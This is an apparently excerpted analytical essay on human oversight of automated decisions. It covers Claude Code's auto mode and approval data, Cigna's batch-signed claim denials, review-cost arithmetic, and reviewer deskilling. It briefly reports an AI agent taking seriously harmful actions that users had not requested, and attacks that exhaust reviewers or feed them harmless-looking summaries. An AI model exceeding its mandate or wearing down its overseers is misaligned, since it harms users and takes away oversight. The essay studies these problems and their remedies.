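Anthropic benefits when Claude can work without interruption, and it used the study to support a change to its own product. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where a mistake could not destroy anything they owned. Developers may take more care with their own files. But indifference alone would not explain why the testers got worse as the session went on.

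Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because people may choose manual approval for different kinds of work.

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, and in October it announced the same default for most Claude apps. For those users, software now approves most actions unless they change the setting. This looks more like a justified revision than most changes to company safety policies do, because Anthropic made it openly and published evidence that the automated check catches more. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

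However, the evidence compares the automated check with people who had largely stopped reading the requests. Asking them fewer, more important questions might also have worked. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents but only 3% of individual requests. Many of the rejected plans were probably unwanted rather than dangerous, but the difference suggests that people still read plans.

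### What users do when they can choose

If 99% of requests are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them, so an approval rate of 97% does not prove that people are careless. Users' settings are more informative, because they show how many people have stopped reviewing individual actions. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change or delete almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off.

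Anthropic studied how users' approval habits change with experience in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, published in February 2026. New users let Claude act without approval in about 20% of sessions. Users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%, according to jc-aiwiki, a site that summarizes AI research. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users.

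Anthropic infers that experienced users stop checking every action and instead step in when needed. These users interrupted more often, whereas they should have interrupted less if they had simply stopped watching. Stepping in when needed could be better supervision than approving a hundred commands by reflex.

The Decoder considered the rise in interruptions small. People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to safety, such as changing their minds, and experienced users may set harder tasks that need more correction. The figures therefore show that experienced users stay involved, but not that they catch more harmful actions.

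Interrupting also works only if the user has time to do it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but a command can delete a database in one second. An experienced user who watches and interrupts is "on the loop", and a limit on autonomy would not allow this for high-stakes actions, even if the user was attentive.

### Cigna's 1.2-second refusals

Programmers who approve commands carelessly mostly endanger their own work, but an insurer's doctors make decisions about other people, and the insurer may save money when the doctors hurry. ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal. At that rate, 300,000 refusals would take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 10,000 hours at two minutes each.

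Cigna's PxDx system checked whether each patient's test or procedure was on the company's list of those accepted for the diagnosis. If it was not, the software proposed a denial, and doctors signed the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said.

Before PxDx, the cost of human review protected some patients. Former executives told ProPublica that refusing a claim could cost a few hundred dollars in staff time, so Cigna often found it cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that this would produce 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. A full review of each claim could have cost more than that, but signing refusals in batches cost almost nothing, and Cigna added the test.

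Cigna called it "incorrect" to say that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), it said they reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before signing. It also disputed the 1.2-second figure. Speed does not prove the refusals were wrong, since comparing two codes takes little time. But if the doctors only compared codes, their medical training added little to the decision.

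Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed their claim for the unpaid benefits. It also found that three of the six patients could not sue over PxDx, because Cigna's evidence showed their claims had not gone through it. But the court let the other three proceed with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to them and violated California law. Their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and the judge rejected Cigna's view that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

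At that stage the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish what the doctors did. In August 2026 the two sides were still gathering evidence, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and the court had scheduled a trial for November 2027. Cigna had adopted the system more than a decade before the 2023 report. In the earlier trust example, a firm gained more from a breach the longer customers took to notice, and the table covered delays of up to five years.

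### The price of careful review

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions a day, 10 of which are harmful. Suppose also that a reviewer catches 80% of the harmful actions when spending two minutes on each proposed action, but 20% when spending ten seconds.

| Review | Staff hours a day | Harmful actions caught | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two minutes on every action | 33.3 | 8 | 2 |
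| Ten seconds on every action | 2.8 | 2 | 8 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Two minutes on the 100 riskiest actions | 3.3 | 6.4 | 3.6 |

Careful review needs more than four full-time people, while one person can do a quick review in a morning. Both produce 1,000 signed decisions, so an outsider who sees only the signatures cannot tell which review took place.

Spending the extra 30.6 hours catches six more harmful actions. At $100 an hour, catching each one costs about $510. If a harmful action costs the firm less than that, perhaps because customers bear most of the damage, the firm saves money by rushing.

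Better software makes careful review harder to justify. If only one action in 1,000 is harmful, the reviewers still work 33.3 hours a day, but each extra harmful action they catch costs about $5,100. They also see long runs of safe requests, which seem to make people less attentive, so they might catch fewer than 80% of the harmful actions.

The last row of the table assumes that software can pick out the 100 riskiest actions and that these include eight of the ten harmful ones. Reviewers then spend about half an hour more than they would rushing through all 1,000 actions, but catch more than three times as many harmful ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same argument about two systems that watch a coding agent, one that sends a person five actions a day to review and one that sends 500. The second can be less safe because it exhausts the reviewer.

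Microsoft has argued that software should send people only the higher-impact or uncertain actions for review, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Selective review would break a limit that covers all 1,000 actions, because no person would decide on the other 900. A firm that cannot afford careful review of everything might protect people better by openly narrowing its limit than by keeping the full limit in name only.

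Selective review also depends on the software that chooses the cases. If the software overlooks a new kind of harm, no person will see it. The *Singapore Consensus* describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries.

### Ways to keep reviewers thinking

Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested whether holding airline pilots accountable for their decisions in simulated flights made them more likely to check those decisions, and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may already have been more conscientious. A rule that names a responsible doctor or commander may therefore make it easier to assign blame without making the review more careful.

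Reviewers could also decide before they see the machine's answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms, then saw the AI's assessment and could revise their own. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had flagged something they had missed, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their stated confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason.

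Having people decide before they see the AI's answer leaves a record of their own judgment, so an auditor can see how often the AI changed the outcome. But the trainees' reasons do not show whether seeing the answer first would have made them do worse. The method also saves little labor, because the person has to do the whole job before the AI helps.

An outside auditor could adapt the experiments' method by slipping 50 valid claims into an insurer's queue, each with a proposed refusal. Doctors who catch 80% of bad refusals would stop about 40 of them, while doctors who catch 20% would stop about 10, a difference far too large to be chance. The test could expose doctors who sign refusals without properly reviewing them, provided they could not recognize the planted claims.

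### When reviewers lose their skills

Even an attentive reviewer needs the skill to notice a mistake, and people may lose skills they seldom use. A 2025 study in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* also reviews, compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics began using it routinely. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

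A drop of six percentage points could matter a great deal to patients, but the study was observational. The patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed between the two periods, so the AI might have caused only part of the decline, or none of it.

A later trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% afterward. For less experienced doctors, the rate was 31.9% before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% afterward, but the difference between the before and after rates nearly disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor performed each examination.

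The Norwegian trial followed the same doctors throughout, which makes it better evidence about individual skill. But it was too small to rule out a moderate loss, such as a true fall from 28.3% to about 23% among the experienced doctors. Most doctors also performed only about 100 to 300 examinations with AI, so the trial provides little evidence about the effects of years of dependence. The danger of losing skill is plausible but not yet established.

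If skills do fade, a limit on autonomy becomes more expensive to keep. The insurer in the earlier example pays $10 million a year for 100,000 hours of doctors' time. If its doctors had to spend a tenth of their paid time deciding cases without software to stay in practice, the cost would rise to about $11.1 million. If the insurer skipped the practice, its doctors would catch fewer errors, and customers would have less reason to pay for human approval. In the trust example, requiring practice raises S and skipping it lowers P. Lost skill also makes a limit harder to restore after a firm has dropped it, because few people may still know how to do the work.

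### Decisions too rare to test

Researchers usually give people many more wrong or dangerous cases than those people would meet at work, because otherwise an experiment would take too long. Someone who reviews warnings of a nuclear attack, for example, may never see a real one. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used equal numbers of mammograms from women with and without cancer, although fewer than one woman in a hundred has it in ordinary screening.

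Evidence from routine approvals could make human review of high-stakes decisions look either less or more reliable than it would be. An officer asked to approve a nuclear launch would take more care than someone approving their fiftieth coding request of the day. But the officer might have only minutes to decide, no experience of a real attack and no independent way to check the warning.

In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a computer warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. His decision shows that a person can reject a computer's warning under extreme pressure, but one case cannot show how often people would. Even if officers passed 20 realistic exercises in a row, their true failure rate could be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Officers who suspect they are in an exercise may also behave differently than they would if they believed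 missiles were on the way.
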